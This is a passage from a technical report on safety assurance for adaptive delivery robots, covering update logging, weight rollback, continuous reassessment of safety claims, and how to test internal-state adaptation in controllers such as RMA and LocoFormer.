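For each update, the robot should record the old and new weights, the images that caused the change, the monitor's readings and the thresholds in force. Engineers can test the record by interrupting trial runs at random, restoring an earlier version and checking that it gives exactly the same outputs on stored images as it did before.

When a robot reverts to earlier weights, it should also switch to its slow or halted mode, because it may already be standing in the road and the earlier weights may be the ones that performed badly in snow. It must also revert far enough. If a monitor takes ten minutes to detect a harmful update, the version from five minutes ago already includes that update, so the robot needs a copy from before the damage began or the weights it left the depot with.

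The safety case also needs a record of updates and alarms. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a system of continuous assurance in which an alarm or an update reopens the claims it affects. Engineers collect the changes to the model, the monitor's logs and any incident reports, then classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. They first repeat the automatic checks that take little effort, and leave the most serious claims to human review. For example, if the delivery robot raised three alarms on packed snow, the claims about braking and detecting people would reopen, but the claim about restoring old weights could stay as it was.

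So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that engineers use before deployment, and have demonstrated it on an illustrative scenario. The proposed process would suit a company that reviews its robots' updates overnight. It is too slow to approve an update before the robot's next step, so during a trip the safety argument still has to rely on the range of weights, the monitors and the fallback.

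### If only the internal state changes

With state adaptation, the maker can test one set of weights, and the miles driven still count as evidence for that version. The first claim is then about the range of internal states. In RMA, the walking controller's estimate of conditions is only eight numbers. Engineers can record every value that occurs in testing and have the robot slow down when the estimate leaves that range. This is far easier than checking tens of thousands of weights.

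An unusual combination of numbers can cause trouble even when each number stays within its range. Eight numbers with ten levels each have 100 million combinations. Most will never occur, but engineers need to find out which ones can occur.

The order of events also matters. A controller may handle ice and a heavy parcel separately but fail when someone removes the parcel while the robot is sliding. Tests should include sudden changes, sensor faults and interruptions, such as a passer-by lifting the robot over a snowdrift and setting it down on ice. In each case, engineers can measure how long the estimate takes to recover and whether the robot stays safe in the meantime. LocoFormer needs longer test sequences than RMA because it has a longer memory.

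Reversal is simpler because the robot only has to clear its state. It then has no estimate of the ground until it has moved for a while, so engineers must also test how it behaves just after a reset, including on ice.

A fixed-weight robot still needs an OOD detector and a fallback. Its risk monitor can use a fixed reference, although overlapping frames would still distort its statistics. Koopman's warning about changed surroundings also applies. A million failure-free miles on dry pavement are weak evidence that the robot is safe in snow, even if its weights have not changed.
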